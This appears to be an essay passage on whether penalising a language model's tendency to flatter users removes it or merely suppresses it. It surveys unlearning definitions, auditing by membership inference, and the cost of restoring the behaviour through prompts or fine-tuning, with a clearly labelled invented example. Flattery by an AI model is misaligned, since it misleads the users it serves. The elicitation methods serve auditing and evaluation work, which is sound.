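*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes reserving "unlearning" for making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Suppose a model becomes good at mathematics by training on a set of examples, and a developer then suppresses its answers to those examples. The model can still solve new problems that a model retrained without the examples could not, so under this definition it hasn't unlearned them.

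A model can also meet this standard and still show the behaviour. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains why by defining two never-trained controls. Suppose 10,000 flattering replies are scattered through a model's training data and a developer has collected 500 of them. In the paper's terms, untraining aims to match a model trained without those 500. That model would still have learned flattery from the other 9,500, so untraining may correctly change almost nothing. Unlearning aims to match a model trained without any of the 10,000.

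A treatment can therefore stop a behaviour and leave its source in place, or it can erase everything that certain data contributed and leave the model behaving much as before. He and colleagues' experiment shows how the second outcome could happen with a tendency, since the untouched model followed about a quarter of misleading hints without any training to do so.

Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to behaviours that come from an identifiable part of the training data. They exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in pictures, which may come from so many different examples that there is no natural set to leave out of training. A general wish to please users may have the same problem, and then there would be no clear way to choose a control model.

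### Four answers

People who think that the distinction is real and testable can point to a formal definition. Triantafillou and colleagues set out a standard version, which compares two procedures: treating a trained model, and retraining one from scratch without the unwanted data. Both involve chance, so each produces a range of possible networks. For every set R of networks, the definition requires

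$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{treated} \in R] + \delta$$

and the same with the two procedures exchanged. If ε and δ are close to 0, the procedures produce any given kind of network almost equally often, and no test can reliably tell their results apart. Now suppose that some test flags 60% of treated networks and 10% of retrained ones. With δ at 0, e^ε must be at least 0.6/0.1 = 6, so ε is at least 1.8. If the developer of the treatment had promised an ε of 0.5, the promise was false.

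*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) proposes an auditor of this kind. It computes a lower bound on ε using membership inference attacks, which predict whether a particular example was in the training data. A high bound proves that some influence remains, but a low bound doesn't prove that the influence is gone, because a better attack might raise it.

The definition is also limited because it describes a procedure over many random runs, while a developer usually wants to know about one particular network. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) also presents multi-stage training as a fundamental barrier to matching a retrained model, and developers normally train language models in stages. Still, the case for a real difference is good. Lee and colleagues' two models had almost the same outputs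 but relearned Korean at very different speeds, and something in the weights must explain that.

A more cautious view is that the difference is real but a matter of degree, just as one glass can be more fragile than another. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman built an account of dispositions on such comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the situations in which the stimulus occurs. Suppression and removal would then be different ranges on one scale, as Lee and colleagues' partly damaged networks suggest.

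The situations are hard to count because there may be infinitely many, and there is no agreed way to weight them. Suppose a model flatters in 60% of conversations about the user's poetry and in 1% of all others. Its overall rate is about 1.6% if one in a hundred conversations is about the user's poetry and about 13% if one in five is, and neither proportion is the correct one.

That problem favours a third view, on which "removed" has no definite meaning until someone says which interventions the model must withstand. Kittle retells an example in which a worker wraps vases in foam and a vandal tries and fails to smash them through the wrapping. The worker is right that the vases are disposed to break when hit, and the vandal is right that they aren't, because the two have different conditions in mind. Whether Xu, Yue and colleagues' model still had its knowledge similarly depended on the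 test, since altered prompts did not bring the knowledge back but fine-tuning did.

This makes each claim definite, but it needs a limit on how much training is allowed. Enough training will produce almost any behaviour in almost any capable network, so without a limit no motivation would ever count as removed. A fair comparison has to subtract the effect that the same intervention would have on a network that never learned the motivation.

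The most radical view is that the question makes a category mistake by treating a motivation as a separable part of the network. An engineer can lower a car's top speed but can't remove it, because it results from the engine, gears, weight and shape together. If a network's motivations are like that, asking whether one is still in there makes no sense. This view is supported by Ramsey, Stich and Garon's doubts about separable beliefs, Lee's suspicion that removal using little compute is an incoherent goal, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem that one can find any suitable algorithm in a network using unrestricted maps.

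But a car's top speed can still be easy or hard to restore. If a mechanic has fitted a speed limiter, disconnecting it brings the old speed back in minutes, whereas a car with a smaller engine needs a new one. The objection counts against asking where a motivation is stored. It doesn't count against asking how much work it takes to bring the behaviour back, and that question has an answer even if the motivation has no location. (The experiments with gradient routing also show that at least some tendencies can have separate locations, if training puts them there.)

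### Measuring what it takes to bring a behaviour back

Researchers could therefore replace the verdict with a set of costs. For each kind of intervention k, they would fix a target, such as flattery in 20% of conversations, and find the lowest cost C at which the intervention reaches it. They would then divide by the cost for a never-trained control:

$$r_k = \frac{C_k(\text{treated model})}{C_k(\text{never-trained control})}$$

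A ratio of 1 means the behaviour is as hard to produce as in a model that never had the tendency. A ratio well below 1 suggests some of the tendency remains, and a ratio above 1 means something now makes the behaviour harder to produce. When the ratio r measures further training, 1 − r is Ebbinghaus's savings.

| Intervention | What to count | What a low ratio suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Prompts tried | Some inputs still bring out the behaviour |
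| New contexts | Settings tried | The suppression depends on the settings used in training |
| Internal edits | Size of the change | The old mechanism is intact but blocked or outweighed |
| Further training | Examples needed | The weights need little change to produce the behaviour |

With the control, we don't need to decide in advance which interventions are mimics. An attack that could force any answer out of any model would be equally easy on the treated model and the control, so its ratio would be about 1 and it would provide no evidence. For a motivation, the control must also recognise the relevant situations as well as the treated model does.

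In a hypothetical example, two developers penalise flattery in copies of the same model, and both copies stop flattering in ordinary tests. An auditor searches for a prompt that brings each model's flattery back to a target rate. In a separate test, the auditor fine-tunes each model on flattering replies until it flatters at that rate in ordinary conversation.

| Invented example | Control | Model A | Model B |
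|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 400 | 40 | 380 |
| Ratio to control | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Training examples | 200 | 190 | 30 |
| Ratio to control | 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Judged by prompts, A kept far more of its old tendency than B. Judged by training, B kept far more than A.

This could happen if A's developer applied the penalties only in ordinary conversation. A would learn a strong aversion to flattery there, which would slow retraining, but an unusual format would still bring the flattery out. In B, a late layer cancels the pull toward flattery in every context, so prompts rarely get past it, but a little training undoes the cancelling. Lu and colleagues found something similar in image generators. The Task Vector method held up better than STEREO against unfinished pictures but worse against added noise, although their tests lacked a never-trained control.

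Which model is better depends on who will have access to it. If users can only send prompts, B is preferable. If the weights are public, A is closer to a model that never flattered, but 190 examples is still very little training. A developer needs both the ratio, which is evidence about what the penalty left behind, and the number of examples, which shows how easily someone could bring the behaviour back.

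The main drawback of this measure is that it doesn't give a single answer. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.53 for A and 0.55 for B, which hides how the models differ on each intervention. One model clearly beats another only if it does at least as well on every intervention, and many pairs of models won't meet that condition. The effort each intervention takes also depends on the target rate and the auditor's skill at finding prompts. A ratio near 1 can also hide a surviving tendency, as in model A, where the leftover flattery and the learned aversion roughly cancel out in the training test.

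A defender of the plain distinction would say that these measurements are only symptoms. A patient's temperature and blood count can suggest different diagnoses, but the patient either has the infection or doesn't. On this view, models A and B got different scores because they differed internally, but both still had a pull towards flattery. The auditor has found two suppressed motivations and lacks only the tools to see them directly. Samanta and colleagues' small network supports the defender. Its designers knew what every part did, so they could identify what Lewis calls the causal basis, which here was that feature B still pushed its own output up while a lowered bias held the output down.

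That reply is fair wherever someone has identified the mechanism. In those cases, knowing whether the motivation was removed or suppressed is more useful than a table of how much effort it took to bring it back, because it lets us predict the effects of interventions nobody has tried. For motivations in large language models, nobody has yet identified a mechanism in that much detail, and some may have no single basis to find. An auditor can still compare two such models by the effort needed to bring the motivation back, without first showing that it has an underlying mechanism.
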